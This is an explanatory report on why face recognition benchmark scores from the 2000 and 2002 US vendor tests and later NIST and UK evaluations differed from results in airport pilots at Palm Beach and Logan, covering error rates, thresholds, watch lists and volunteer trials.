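# Why Benchmark Scores of AI Systems Differ from Results in the Field: The Early Face Recognition Pilots and Later Trials

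## How face recognition systems worked in 2001 and how their errors are counted

A benchmark is a fixed test used to compare AI systems by score, and buyers often treat the score as a forecast of how a system will perform in use. Face recognition, which automatically matches a picture of a face to stored photographs of known people, was an early case in which benchmark scores and field results differed greatly. In March 2003 the organisers of a large US government test reported that the best systems confirmed people's identity 90% of the time, a figure the press quoted widely. In 2002 a system from a leading maker had matched volunteers who walked past its cameras at Palm Beach International Airport in Florida 47% of the time.

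### From a video picture to an alarm

A face recognition surveillance system in 2001 consisted of closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras, a computer, a database of photographs and a person at a screen. Visionics, the New Jersey company whose FaceIt software ran in the Palm Beach trial, described how its software worked in *Adaptive Surveillance* (2001), a report to the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department. The software first finds the faces in the incoming video and crops them out. It then compares each face with a watch list, a database of people whom the police have designated, and alerts the operator if a match scores above a level that the operator can adjust.

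Before comparing faces, the computer reduces each one to a template, a short string of numbers used in place of the photograph. Templates took between 84 and 1,300 bytes, according to *Biometrics for Border Security*, a November 2002 study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. FaceIt's templates took 84 bytes, about as much as one line of typed text.

The two leading makers built their templates differently. Visionics used local feature analysis, which records dozens of small regions around the eyes, nose, mouth and cheeks, along with their positions relative to one another. Viisage used the eigenface method, which treats the face as a whole. A computer derives a set of standard grey images, called eigenfaces, from a large collection of portraits, and can then express almost any new face as a mixture of about 100 to 125 of them. The template records how much of each eigenface is in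 the mixture. Local feature analysis tolerated a smile or a frown, but GAO judged it ineffective once a head turned more than about 25 degrees to the side or tilted more than about 15 degrees up or down. A traveller looking up at a departures board could easily exceed the upward limit.

Evaluators call the stored photographs the gallery and the new image the probe. The system compares the two and produces a similarity score, which is higher for a closer resemblance. It raises an alarm when the best score reaches a set threshold. Security Sales & Integration's *ADT and Visionics Team Up for Facial Recognition System* described a version of FaceIt for airports and government buildings in which an operator then verifies each match and the system discards the images that match nobody.

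In ordinary surveillance, lighting and shadows vary, there is glare, and a fixed camera is often at the wrong distance or angle for a good picture. Visionics wrote that its software could still find faces in such conditions, but that poor pictures significantly reduced the accuracy of matching. The company's remedy was to grade each face picture for blur, lighting and pose, correct what software could correct, adjust the camera, and follow a face from frame to frame so that several weak comparisons might combine into a stronger one. GAO's auditors concluded that the technology worked best on cooperative people in steady light, without hats or sunglasses, who looked straight at the camera one at a time. These conditions are more typical of police photographs than of airport concourses.

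### Verification, identification and the watch list

The same software can perform three different tasks, and an accuracy figure means little until one knows which task it describes.

In verification, a person claims an identity, for example by presenting a passport, and the system compares the new picture with the stored photograph of that one person. In identification, the person makes no claim, but the evaluators know that he or she is somewhere in the gallery of stored photographs. The system ranks the whole gallery by similarity, and the evaluators count a success if the right person comes first or, under a looser standard, within the first ten or twenty. A detective searching an electronic book of police photographs uses the system this way. In a watch-list search, the person may not be in the gallery, so the system has to decide whether a passer-by is on the list before it can supply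 a name.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003), the report behind the 90% figure, observed that watch-list search is typically the hardest of these tasks. In identification, the person being searched for is always in the gallery, so the system can return its best guesses. At an airport almost nobody is on the watch list, but every passer-by still resembles someone on it more than the others. A ranking alone is therefore useless, and the results depend on the threshold.

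The number of comparisons makes matters worse. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, gave the formal definitions. Let s(i, j) be the similarity between gallery photograph i and probe j, and let t be the threshold. An impostor in a verification test faces one photograph, and the system wrongly accepts him if that single score reaches t. An unlisted passer-by faces the entire list, and a false alarm follows if the largest of all the scores reaches t:

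false alarm rate = (number of unlisted probes j for which the maximum of s(i, j) over all i is at least t) ÷ (number of unlisted probes)

A passer-by who isn't on the watch list sets off a false alarm if their face scores above the threshold against any one photograph on it. Adding a photograph can raise a passer-by's highest score but never lower it. So unless the software rescales its scores when the list changes, a longer list produces at least as many false alarms at the same threshold. To reduce false alarms, an operator has to raise the threshold, and the system then misses more of the people it is meant to find.

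Grother and colleagues also showed that verification and identification are special cases of the watch list task. Verification is the watch list task with only one person on the list. Identification is the same task with the threshold set so low that everyone triggers an alarm. The 90% score was a verification score, so it corresponds to the smallest possible list.

The people in front of the camera differ as well. Someone who wants to get through a door has reason to stand still and face the lens, while a passer-by has none and a wanted person has reason to avoid it. GAO noted that face recognition was the only workable biometric technology (one that measures bodily traits) that did not need the subject's cooperation. This made it attractive for surveillance, but GAO also found that it was much better at recognising people who were trying to use it correctly.

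### The threshold and the two error rates

Two rates describe how well a watch-list system performs. The detection rate is the share of appearances by listed people that the system correctly flags. The false alarm rate is the share of unlisted people who set off an alarm or, in some tests, the share of face captures (single pictures of one face) that do so. Counting captures instead of people can greatly change the false alarm rate. Visionics pointed out that a person in view for ten seconds can yield 300 pictures, because video runs at up to 30 frames a second. If one of those pictures sets off a false alarm, the rate for that person is about 0.33% by captures and 100% by people.

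The two rates rise and fall together. Suppose nine people walk past a camera, and four of them are on the watch list. Each invented score below, from 0 to 100, is a person's highest similarity to any photograph on the list. For the four listed people, that photograph is their own.

| Passer-by | On the list? | Highest score | Threshold 50 | Threshold 60 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
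| A | yes | 91 | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| B | yes | 78 | alarm | alarm | alarm | – |
| C | yes | 66 | alarm | alarm | – | – |
| D | yes | 52 | alarm | – | – | – |
| E | no | 71 | alarm | alarm | alarm | – |
| F | no | 63 | alarm | alarm | – | – |
| G | no | 55 | alarm | – | – | – |
| H | no | 44 | – | – | – | – |
| I | no | 31 | – | – | – | – |
| Detection rate | | | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
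| False alarm rate (share of unlisted people) | | | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

No threshold gets all nine right, because E, who is not on any list, scores higher than C and D, who are. Better lighting or a better algorithm might separate the two groups of scores, but moving the threshold only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. The right balance depends on the use. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin, Wilson and Przybocki, 2000) gave the example of a bank, which may prefer to let a few impostors use its cash machines rather than irritate its customers, while people guarding a secure area will want the opposite.

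Either rate is therefore almost useless without the other. The maker of the invented system could truthfully advertise that it catches every wanted person, or that it never raises a false alarm. Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001), in *Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000*, complained that vendors and would-be customers were quoting outstanding specifications that were "virtually useless" without the details of the test behind them. American City & County's *Face Recognition Gets Lift, U.S. Says* later left out similar details when it reported the 90% score "with an error rate of 1 percent". The 1% was only the share of impostors whom the system accepted. At the same threshold, it rejected 10% of the people who were who they claimed to be.

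Even a properly stated pair of error rates applies only to the people on whom evaluators measured it. A site normally sets its threshold once and keeps it, and Grother and colleagues stressed that at a fixed threshold both rates vary between groups of people. A setting that gave 1% false alarms in the laboratory may give a different rate at an airport. Measuring that rate requires an independent record of who was really on the watch list, which evaluators call the ground truth. They have this record for stored photographs and volunteers, but not for a crowd of strangers.

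### Technology, scenario and operational evaluation

Phillips, Martin, Wilson and Przybocki worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. In an article published in February 2000, they proposed three kinds of evaluation, ranging from general to specific.

A technology evaluation tests algorithms alone. An independent group gives every participant the same stored data, and it has kept part of the data hidden so that nobody can tune a system to it in advance. The aim is to measure the state of the art and find the most promising approaches, and anyone with the data can repeat the test exactly. The organisers need pictures that spread the scores out, because every system scores near 100% if the pictures are too easy and fails if they are too hard. The results are therefore useful for ranking algorithms, but the scores themselves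 depend partly on which pictures the organisers picked.

A scenario evaluation tests complete systems, including cameras and lighting, on live people in a staged version of the intended use, such as the door of a secure room. Evaluators use it to establish whether the technology is mature enough for that kind of use. Each system has its own camera, so each receives slightly different pictures. Because the subjects are live, evaluators can repeat the test only approximately.

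An operational evaluation tests whether one particular system meets the requirements at one particular place. The article's example is system X verifying the people who enter secure building Y.

Blackburn and colleagues used the scheme to advise buyers to look up the technology results for the pictures most like their own, invite a few of the better systems to a scenario evaluation for their own application, and try the winner at the real site for an extended period before buying it. The researchers' own test in 2000 shows why few people got that far. It included a small scenario evaluation of access control, but a full one would have taken weeks and many more volunteers, and the vendors were taking part unpaid. One of the eight companies that had signed up withdrew beforehand, calling the test "too unconstrained for our currently released product".

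The later steps test things that stored pictures cannot. In 2003 Phillips and colleagues listed several, including how users behave, how staff handle exceptions and how a system fits into an organisation's work. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical* still recommends the same sequence to legislators, and compares it to testing an engine, then trying the car on a track, then racing it. When the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* surveyed the field with data from April 2023, NIST was testing algorithms and the Department of Homeland Security was running staged trials, but there was still no independent body that conducted and published operational tests across different sites.

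*An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* covered uses that give people some control over how the picture is taken, and it expressly excluded recognition from surveillance photographs. Its scheme can be extended fairly easily to watch lists, but airports and city police were about to buy systems for the use it had excluded.

### Who wanted the systems

The US government funded face recognition from the start. The Defense Department's counterdrug programme began sponsoring research in 1993, along with a shared database of faces and a series of tests. The Navy's Office of Naval Research supported the research that led to FaceIt. By 2000 companies were selling finished products. So many agencies were asking how well these worked that the counterdrug office and two partners commissioned the test that Blackburn and colleagues ran.

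Most early customers used face recognition for limited tasks. By the time of GAO's study, 17 US states were using Viisage's software to find people who held identity documents under more than one name, and Mexico's electoral institute was searching for duplicate voters. Casinos watched for known card counters. The London borough of Newham went further in October 1998, when it connected face recognition to its street cameras. Visionics said this was because no team of operators could watch all 240 of them. But the company did not regard recognition in crowds as a solved problem. In January 2001 it described a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop a system that could identify uncooperative people at a distance and in crowds.

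After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airports wanted to install what had been a research goal. Visionics, which merged into a company called Identix in June 2002, took part in pilots at four US airports, including Palm Beach. Two laws, the USA Patriot Act and the Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act, required NIST to study which biometrics would suit the borders. Nextgov's *Biometrics urged for border* (2003) reported NIST's conclusion that a combination of fingerprints and faces would work best. According to Government Technology, the 2002 vendor test, which produced the 90% score, was a response to the same laws. The new Transportation Security Administration was among its sponsors. The organisers used only stored images because, as GAO explained, live capture involved too many variables to give all participants an equal test.

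## Tests on stored images

Airports that considered face recognition after September 2001 could consult a recent public comparison of commercial products, the Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000. Two defence agencies and the research arm of the Justice Department sponsored it, and Blackburn and colleagues published the results in February 2001. The 90% score came from the Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002, which Phillips and colleagues ran in July and August 2002. They published it in March 2003, when the main airport trials were over, so no airport can have started its trial because of that score. The 2000 test is the better guide to what buyers could have known, and the 2002 test is the better guide to what the software could do with good photographs.

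Both were technology evaluations, although the 2000 test also included a small live trial with three people.

### The 2000 test

Blackburn and colleagues opened the test to any company that sold a face recognition system in the United States. Eight signed up, three dropped out, and the other five each had a week in May or June 2000 at a Navy centre in Crane, Indiana. Each company received 13,872 pictures of faces and had 72 hours to compare every picture with every other, a total of more than 192 million comparisons. Visionics, Lau Technologies and the German firm C-VIS finished. Banque-Tec got through about 9,000 pictures and Miros about 4,000. The organisers considered six ways of dealing with this and finally published image results only for the three companies that finished, since the other two might have gained an advantage by taking longer over each comparison.

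Once the software had given every pair of pictures a similarity score, the organisers could pick any set of pictures as the gallery and any other as the probes, and work out the error rates without running the software again. In one experiment, the gallery held portraits taken under studio lights and the probes were pictures of the same people outdoors. Another used the same gallery, but its probes were taken in a room with ceiling lights. The difference between the two results is roughly the increase in errors caused by daylight.

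Turning the head had little effect on accuracy up to 25 degrees but reduced it greatly beyond 40. The organisers tested this with pictures of 200 people who had faced in set directions under controlled conditions, so the angle was almost the only thing that changed. To test distance, they filmed people walking towards a consumer camcorder in a hallway under ceiling lights and took frames at two, three and five metres. All three systems did worse as the distance grew. Of all the experiments, this one came closest to the airports' intended use, and Blackburn and colleagues compared its setup to the cheap video surveillance in building lobbies and convenience stores.

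Among the lighting conditions, the systems did worst on outdoor pictures, much worse than on pictures taken under ceiling lights. To test resolution, the organisers digitally shrank sharp portraits until the pupils were 60, 45, 30 or 15 pixels apart. Every system did worst at 15 pixels, but most did slightly better at 45 than at 60, and the organisers suggested that slight smoothing might help. Shrinking a sharp portrait doesn't reproduce the blur and poor focus of a distant face, so this experiment probably overstated how well the systems would recognise people far from the camera. Changes of facial expression affected identification more than verification, and moderate file compression did not reduce accuracy.

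The organisers gave their most exact figures for the effect of elapsed time. They matched 467 pictures from 1998, the probes, with a gallery of about 227 people photographed roughly a year later. The best system put the right person first 55% of the time when the gallery portraits had studio lighting, and 35% when they had ordinary ceiling lighting, like the probes. On an older set of pictures, taken at least 18 months apart, the best score was 65%. Everyone in these pictures had posed for the camera and was in the gallery, which makes the task easier than a watch-list search. The experiment was small, but the public report, released seven months before the attacks, showed that the best commercial software could fail on nearly half of its attempts when the photographs were taken a year apart.

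Blackburn and colleagues thought such results had some value as forecasts. They wrote that the results for the pictures closest to a buyer's own situation would show "to a reasonable extent" what to expect. They also warned that they had not written the report "to be a buyer's guide", and that some of the experiments might have no relation to a particular reader's problem. An airport that followed this advice would have turned to the hallway videos and the year-old portraits and found scores that fell with distance and a best result of 55%. No experiment combined all the airport's difficulties. Most changed one condition at a time, while a traveller on a concourse may be far away, badly lit and looking sideways, and may only slightly resemble an old photograph.

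### Keeping the test pictures secret

In both tests the companies worked on pictures they had never seen, which evaluators call sequestered data. The practice goes back to the Defense Department's earlier research programme, FERET, which collected 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people. The programme released some of the pictures to developers and withheld the rest, and by 2000 nobody outside the government had used more than a third of the collection.

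Blackburn and colleagues wrote that once researchers have used any test set widely and published results on it, developers learn its properties and can adjust their algorithms to suit. They believed this had begun to happen with the FERET pictures, so they scored individual companies only on pictures that the government had collected since the last FERET test in 1996. They used the older pictures to measure the progress of the field as a whole, and reported only the best score on them, without naming the company. The organisers wiped the pictures from each company's disks at the end of its session. In 2002 Phillips and colleagues required every company to finish tuning its system before it arrived at the test site, a naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia.

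These precautions rule out leaked test data as an explanation of the gap between the laboratory and the airport. The best systems of 2002 could match new faces at the reported rates. Sequestering the test images guarantees that the faces are new, but it doesn't make the pictures any more like those a ceiling camera takes.

### The 2002 test and its 90%

For the main part of the 2002 test, the State Department supplied photographs of people who had applied in Mexico for US visas. Phillips and colleagues used 121,589 pictures of 37,437 people, with at least three of each person. The earliest picture went into the gallery, and two later ones served as probes. Having three pictures of each person also gave them good reason to trust the identity labels, since a clerk would have had to make the same mistake three times to split one person into two identities.

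Eight companies took this part of the test. Each had 11 days to make about 15 billion comparisons on the equivalent of three powerful workstations. Cognitec and Identix both confirmed 90% of genuine claims while accepting 1% of impostors. Eyematic confirmed 87%, C-VIS and Viisage about 65%, Imagis 59%, VisionSphere 53% and Dream Mirh 34%. The widely quoted 90% therefore described two of the eight products, and neither was from Viisage, one of the two leading makers.

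Identix, which tied for first on the visa photographs, had absorbed Visionics a month before the test began. Visionics made the system that matched volunteers 47% of the time at Palm Beach. The two tests may have used different versions of the software, but the choice of a weak supplier can hardly explain the Palm Beach result.

The organisers also chose the 1% limit on accepted impostors. The two leading systems confirmed 82% of genuine claims when the organisers allowed only 0.1% of impostors through, and 96% when they allowed 10%.

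Phillips and colleagues also used the photographs to score the other tasks. The table gives the best system's result for several combinations of task and picture, all at a false accept or false alarm rate of 1%.

| Task | Pictures | Best system's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Indoor visa photographs | 90% |
| Verification | Outdoor photographs, taken on the same day as the indoor gallery | 54% |
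| Watch list of 25 people | Indoor visa photographs | 77% |
| Watch list of 300 people | Indoor visa photographs | 69% |
| Watch list of 3,000 people | Indoor visa photographs | 56% |

The first and fourth rows use photographs from the same archive and differ only in the task. The score fell from 90% to 69% when the software had to search a list of 300 people and raise no alarm for anyone else. Grother (2004) offered an explanation in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report*. In an ordinary verification test, the impostor is a random stranger who claims a random identity. An unlisted passer-by in a watch-list search corresponds to a much more dangerous impostor, who always claims to be the person on the list they most resemble. The false alarm rate is calculated in exactly the same way for the passer-by and this second impostor.

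Phillips and colleagues found that success fell by about the same number of points each time the watch list doubled in length. The best system lost 21 points as the list grew from 25 to 3,000 people, or about three points per doubling. They advised keeping watch lists as small as possible. Grother later corrected an error in their report. A graph comparing all eight systems on the watch-list task gave the list's length as 3,000, when it had been 800. Anyone who relied on that graph would have thought the systems could handle a list almost four times as long as the one tested.

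Some of the scores also depended on a technique called normalisation. Some faces look a little like everybody, and they collect high scores against the whole gallery. Normalisation corrects for this by comparing a new picture with many other people as well as with the claimed one. In the simplest version, which Grother tested, each score x becomes

z = (x − m) ÷ s

where m is the average of that picture's scores and s is their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. A high score then counts for less if the same picture scores highly against everyone. Identix's verification rate was 88% without normalisation and 90% with it, and Eyematic's rose from 81% to 87%. Grother conceded that the main report had been optimistic here, since it had normalised each score against a background of 3,000 people, and a real door or passport desk would have to carry out all those extra comparisons for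 each visitor. He also found that a background of fewer than 100 people gave almost the full benefit. The point therefore takes little away from the 90%.

### Daylight, age and the people in the pictures

All ten participating companies took a smaller part of the 2002 test in which the conditions varied. With a gallery of 787 people photographed under studio lights, the best system verified 95% of new same-day indoor pictures but only 54% of same-day outdoor pictures. The three best systems averaged 51% outdoors, and Phillips and colleagues rounded the outdoor result to 50% in their summary. They then tried a gallery of outdoor pictures to see whether the problem came from comparing daylight pictures with studio pictures. The scores were no better, so a police force could not have solved the problem by photographing its suspects outdoors.

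Indoors, the change from studio lamps to ceiling lights hardly affected the leading systems, a clear improvement on two years earlier. Error rates on comparable experiments had halved since 2000. But the people in these pictures were posing, and the ceiling lights were those of an ordinary room. The lighting in an airport terminal with large windows falls somewhere between the indoor and outdoor conditions tested, and a buyer cannot tell exactly where from either experiment.

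Phillips and colleagues grouped the visa pictures by the time between a person's two photographs and found that the best systems' identification rate fell by about five percentage points for each year between them. Verification fell more slowly. The gaps were at most about three years, so the results don't show how much the rate would fall for a wanted person whose only photograph is ten years old.

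Phillips and colleagues also tested two remedies that makers had hoped for. The first was Visionics's plan to combine the evidence from successive video frames. For nearly all the systems, including the best, 100-frame clips of people talking worked no better than a single still picture. The clips showed only 63 people at close range, and each frame was as good as a police portrait, so a long sequence of poor frames might still have helped. The second remedy dealt with turned heads. Software from the University of Freiburg fitted a three-dimensional model to a face and produced a picture of how it would look from the front. On faces turned 45 degrees to the left or right, with only 87 people in the gallery, it raised Identix's identification rate from 26% to 84%. Nobody had yet built this method into the products, so the 26% is the better guide to how the 2002 product would perform on someone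 looking away.

Identification rates also depended on who was in the pictures. The leading systems' rates were six to nine percentage points higher for men than for women, and about 74% for people aged 38 to 42, against 62% for people aged 18 to 22. Grother also compared results by country of birth. Although 98.4% of the pictures showed people born in Mexico, 639 people born in China had also applied for visas in Mexico. On the full gallery of 37,437, Cognitec identified 91% of the Chinese group and 73% of people in general. Part of the reason is that few faces in a mostly Mexican gallery look similar to a Chinese face, so the search is effectively much shorter. The same software can therefore do better or worse depending on how the people on the list compare with the people walking past.

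Phillips and colleagues tried to measure this sort of variation. They drew twelve galleries of 3,000 people from the visa archive, kept the threshold fixed, and recorded how far both error rates moved from one gallery to the next. They wrote that if the spread was large, the test would poorly predict how an installed system would perform. This was a careful test of the effect of changing the people, but all twelve galleries came from one archive, with the same equipment and the same kind of sitter, so the spread doesn't reflect changes in place, camera or behaviour.

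### Why "operational images" did not make it an operational evaluation

In the abstract of their report, Phillips and colleagues described the visa photographs as "operational facial images", and in the introduction they said that they had computed "real-world performance figures" from them. Both phrases are accurate in a narrow sense, because consular staff had taken the pictures in the course of their work and not for an experiment. But "operational" here describes where the pictures came from, whereas in "operational evaluation" it describes where and how the test is done.

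The visa photographs were taken for real use, but in conditions very unlike those of a concourse. US consular offices took them with standard equipment whose specification stayed the same throughout the period. The applicants cooperated. Almost all faced within 10 degrees of straight ahead, with a neutral expression and a closed mouth, and most stood against a white background. Each picture contained one face and no other object in the foreground, so the software could find the face very easily. The organisers said that they had not tested whether the software could find faces in video.

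A test on stored images also leaves out how staff and passers-by behave. Grother pointed out that the impostors made no effort to look like anyone else, since the test simply compared pictures of different people at random. People who want to avoid a match matter more in surveillance, but there was no reason for the archive to include anyone in disguise, and it contained no known examples.

Phillips and colleagues were open about these limits. They wrote that the test was "not a 'buyer's guide' to face recognition" and that it could help with two decisions: whether the technology might meet the needs of an application, and which systems to invite to a scenario evaluation. They warned that even a small change in requirements can sometimes alter the expected performance significantly. The test worked well for these purposes. It separated good algorithms from bad ones and showed that daylight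 and long lists were serious problems. The report contained much of the information that a surveillance buyer needed, a few pages away from the 90% figure.

### NIST's test today

NIST has continued the series, now under the name Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. It labels verification, which compares one picture with another, 1:1, and a search through a gallery 1:N. According to NIST's 2019 *Face Recognition Vendor Test* report, companies no longer bring computers to a naval base but submit compiled software, which keeps its workings hidden. NIST scores the software on four sets of images: frontal police portraits, profile views, webcam pictures and uncontrolled "wild" images. The entries are prototypes, mostly from the research laboratories of commercial suppliers, so a buyer can't assume that the product on sale contains the algorithm that NIST tested.

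The tests have grown much larger. A 2018 NIST report covered more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, and its researchers wrote that accuracy had improved massively in the two decades since the first commercial systems. Biometric Update's 2026 article *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covered a newcomer that ranked slightly above the middle of more than 350 algorithms. On photographs from border crossings, it missed 1.08% of genuine matches at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. The best systems of 2002 missed 10% at a threshold that allowed one in a hundred, though the comparison is rough because the photographs differ. NIST also has a category for faces turned 45 degrees or more, the condition in which Identix once scored 26%.

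*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported in August that the gaps between leading suppliers were narrowing and that they now competed on the size of the galleries they could search, on profile views and on performance in real conditions. A month later TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, climbed high on the 1:N list soon after a strong first appearance in the 1:1 test (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, 2026). A company can earn such a place with stored pictures alone, even if it has never run a system in a public place. Since October 2026 NIST has required new entrants to reach a minimum 1:1 accuracy before they may enter the 1:N test (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026). This is a sensible use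 of the easier task, because it removes weak algorithms before the harder one.

In August 2025, three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), argued in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that scores as high as 99.95% give a misleading picture of how systems perform in use. They called NIST's test "invaluable for tracking advances" in the field, but objected that police forces and others, including London's Metropolitan Police, use it to justify putting systems on the street. They had three objections to relying on the test this way: the pictures are too good, the galleries are too small, and the people in them are not representative.

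The objection about the pictures is the strongest, and the 2002 test supports it, since the leading systems scored about 40 points lower on photos taken outdoors than on those taken indoors. NIST has responded over the years with harder pictures, and by the critics' own account, 14% of its images now come from webcams at service desks. But those images still differ greatly from the ones taken by a camera above a wet street, with motion blur, dense crowds, sunglasses and masks. Canmetin and colleagues are right that a score on webcam images can't simply carry over to street cameras.

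The critics' point about size applies only to some uses. NIST's galleries hold up to 12 million people, and the critics note that some services search hundreds of millions of faces on the internet and that a national police search could also be much larger than the test. Accuracy falls as a gallery grows, as it did in 2002. But searching 12 million faces is a far harder task than checking a street camera's watch list of a few thousand, so the size of NIST's galleries can't explain why such a camera does worse than its algorithm did in the test.

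NIST's results provide evidence on the third objection, about who is in the pictures. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported that differences between demographic groups remained in the September results even as the leading companies changed. The evaluation can therefore reveal unequal performance, at least among the groups in its pictures. The gaps may be larger or smaller on a particular street, because the light, the camera and the local population all change.

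Suppliers interpret the scores more generously. When IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top results in the 1:N test, it called the benchmark one of the industry's most "operationally relevant" evaluations. This claim has the same ambiguity as in 2002. NIST's pictures may well come from real border posts, police stations and service desks, so they are relevant to agencies that search such pictures. But the phrase overstates what a test on stored images can show about surveillance of passers-by.

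### Reusing pictures in the United Kingdom

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, also tests face recognition on stored images. Its reports of October 2025 and March 2026 both reuse images from 2022. Reusing images avoids the slow and expensive work of collecting pictures of people whose identities are certain. It also means that if two algorithms are tested on the same pictures, any difference between their scores must come from the algorithms.

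The drawback is that the cameras, places and people all stay as they were in 2022. As Blackburn and colleagues remarked about the life cycle of test sets, the pictures are useful only as long as developers can't learn their properties. Any group that was missing in 2022 is also still missing. Canmetin and colleagues criticised a similar gap in a report that London's police had relied on, which came from the same laboratory. It had too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody younger than 12, although live face recognition had led to police stops of schoolchildren. Only new pictures of the missing people would show how well new software recognises them.

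## Trials with volunteers at airports and railway stations

Stored test images come with labels showing who each person is, but nobody has such labels for the people passing through a busy checkpoint. If a surveillance system raises no alarm all day, the operator can't tell whether no wanted people came through or the system missed them all.

Organisers of field trials usually plant volunteers in the crowd. They photograph the volunteers beforehand, add the pictures to the gallery, and have the volunteers walk past the cameras while a person or a device logs every pass. A logged pass without a correct alarm is a miss, so the organisers can calculate a detection rate. They calculate the false alarm rate from alarms on strangers at the site. Almost none of these strangers can be in the gallery, so the organisers treat any alarm on them as false and need only an estimate of how many people,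 or face captures, the system processed.

A trial with volunteers lies between a scenario evaluation and an operational one. The building, the light and the crowd are real, but volunteers stand in for wanted people. They have usually had a good photograph taken recently and have no reason to avoid the camera, so their detection rate is probably higher than the rate for fugitives at the same site. Repeated walks by one volunteer also provide less evidence than the same number of walks by different people, because someone the system misses on the first walk due to their glasses or height will probably be missed on the twentieth.

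### Palm Beach

Palm Beach County tested Argus, a surveillance system from Visionics, at one airport security checkpoint in March and April 2002. *Facial Recognition System Test (Phase I) Summary* (Palm Beach County Department of Airports, 2002) covers the first four weeks of a planned eight. Fifteen airport employees served as volunteers, and the gallery held 250 photographs. The system matched the employees in 455 of 958 attempts, or 47%.

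The employees averaged about 64 attempts each, so the result depends heavily on 15 faces. If the system had always recognised some of them and never the others, repeated attempts would have added no information, and the standard error of the 47% would be about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 15). In that case, another group of 15 could easily have scored 35% or 60%, but an unlucky choice of employees can hardly explain a fall from 90%.

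The false alarm rate was about 0.4% of face captures, or two to three false alarms an hour. About 5,000 passengers and staff passed the checkpoint each day and the cameras made about 10,000 captures, which means about 40 false alarms a day. As a share of people, the rate could be as high as 0.8%. The county reported 3,455 alarms, of which 2,374 were correct and 1,081 false. There were five times as many correct alarms as the 455 successful matches because one walk past the cameras could set off several alarms. Correct alarms made up 69% of the total, a figure Visionics could truthfully have advertised even though it depended mostly on how often the 15 employees walked past.

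The airport compared its results with the maker's advertised specifications and listed what had gone wrong. Poor photographs in the gallery caused false alarms and missed matches. Head movement affected both face capture and alarms. Glare on spectacles and tinted lenses made the system less effective, and it needed about 250 lux of directional light. Matching also fell substantially when a volunteer's head was turned 15 to 30 degrees away from the camera in any direction. In the 2000 vendor test, turning the head had made little difference up to 25 degrees, but the people in those pictures had turned to a set angle and held still, in controlled light. The airport did not measure how many of the 503 misses each cause accounted for, so its list records only what the staff running the trial observed. Pelly, an airport official, told Gay (2002), a reporter for Scripps Howard News Service, that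 there were "a lot of issues using this equipment".

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that opposed the technology, obtained the figures under Florida's open-records law. In the ACLU's *Flaws in Face-Recognition at Palm Beach Airport* (2002), Barry Steinhardt, director of its Technology and Liberty Program, called the system "less accurate than a coin toss", even with good recent photographs and volunteers who were not trying to fool it. His point about the test conditions is fair, but the comparison with a coin is misleading, because a coin would also raise an alarm on half of all passengers, while the system did so on fewer than one in a hundred. The ACLU also said there was no sign that the system had flagged any of the suspected criminals who, according to press accounts, made up the gallery. This is not evidence of failure, since nobody knew whether any of them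 had been at the airport.

Visionics responded on 28 May 2002 with a news release that accused "special interests" of making misleading statements and said the false alarms were "easily cleared through visual inspection by a human operator". Steinhardt replied in *ACLU Says Manufacturer is Blaming the Messenger for Failure of Face-Recognition Technology* that an operator could not so quickly release somebody who really resembled a listed terrorist. Steinhardt was right, but the company's defence had a larger weakness, since it dealt only with false alarms. A guard probably could have checked all of those at two or three an hour, but could not have recovered the 503 misses, because the system displayed nothing when it missed someone.

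### Logan and Fresno

Ten of the 19 hijackers of 11 September had boarded at Logan International Airport in Boston. From January to April 2002, the airport tested a Viisage system and a Visionics system at checkpoints in two terminals, with 40 employees as volunteers. According to Kiosk Marketplace's *Logan to test biometrics systems* (2002), one system was to have its camera in a kiosk.

Willing (2003), in *Airport anti-terror systems flub tests*, a report for USA Today, gave 153 detections and 96 misses. Kiosk Marketplace's *ACLU* (2003), which followed the Boston Globe, gave 95 misses. On either count, the systems detected the volunteers on a little over 61% of their passes. Willing called the Logan test the largest made public so far. It did have the most volunteers, but Palm Beach had recorded almost four times as many attempts. Logan's employees made about six passes each, so any one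 person's face affected the detection rate less than at Palm Beach.

Both accounts combine the results of the two systems. If each system had handled half of the passes, one could have detected 80% and the other 42%, and the total would have been the same. The Logan figure therefore describes how the technology performed overall at the airport, but it can't be used to rank the suppliers.

In an extract that the ACLU (2003) published, the independent security contractor who wrote the airport's report also called the number of false positives "excessive" and the operator's work "taxing and strenuous". Each workstation needed at least two people, because one person could not maintain the undivided attention the work required. In the extract, "excessive" refers only to false positives, though Willing applied the word to the rate of inaccuracy in general.

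The error figures behind this complaint are uncertain. Kiosk Marketplace reported three wrong matches. Berinato, in *Disappointment with the performance of facial recognition technology*, reported that false identifications reached 50% for the machines and 1% for the human operators. Three errors in about 250 passes is roughly 1%, so the three are probably the mistakes that remained after the operators had checked. Berinato did not say what the 50% was a share of. It was most likely a share of alarms, since a system that flagged half of all passengers would have brought the checkpoint to a halt. If so, the operators cleared nearly all the false alarms, as Visionics had said they would, but the work took two people at each screen.

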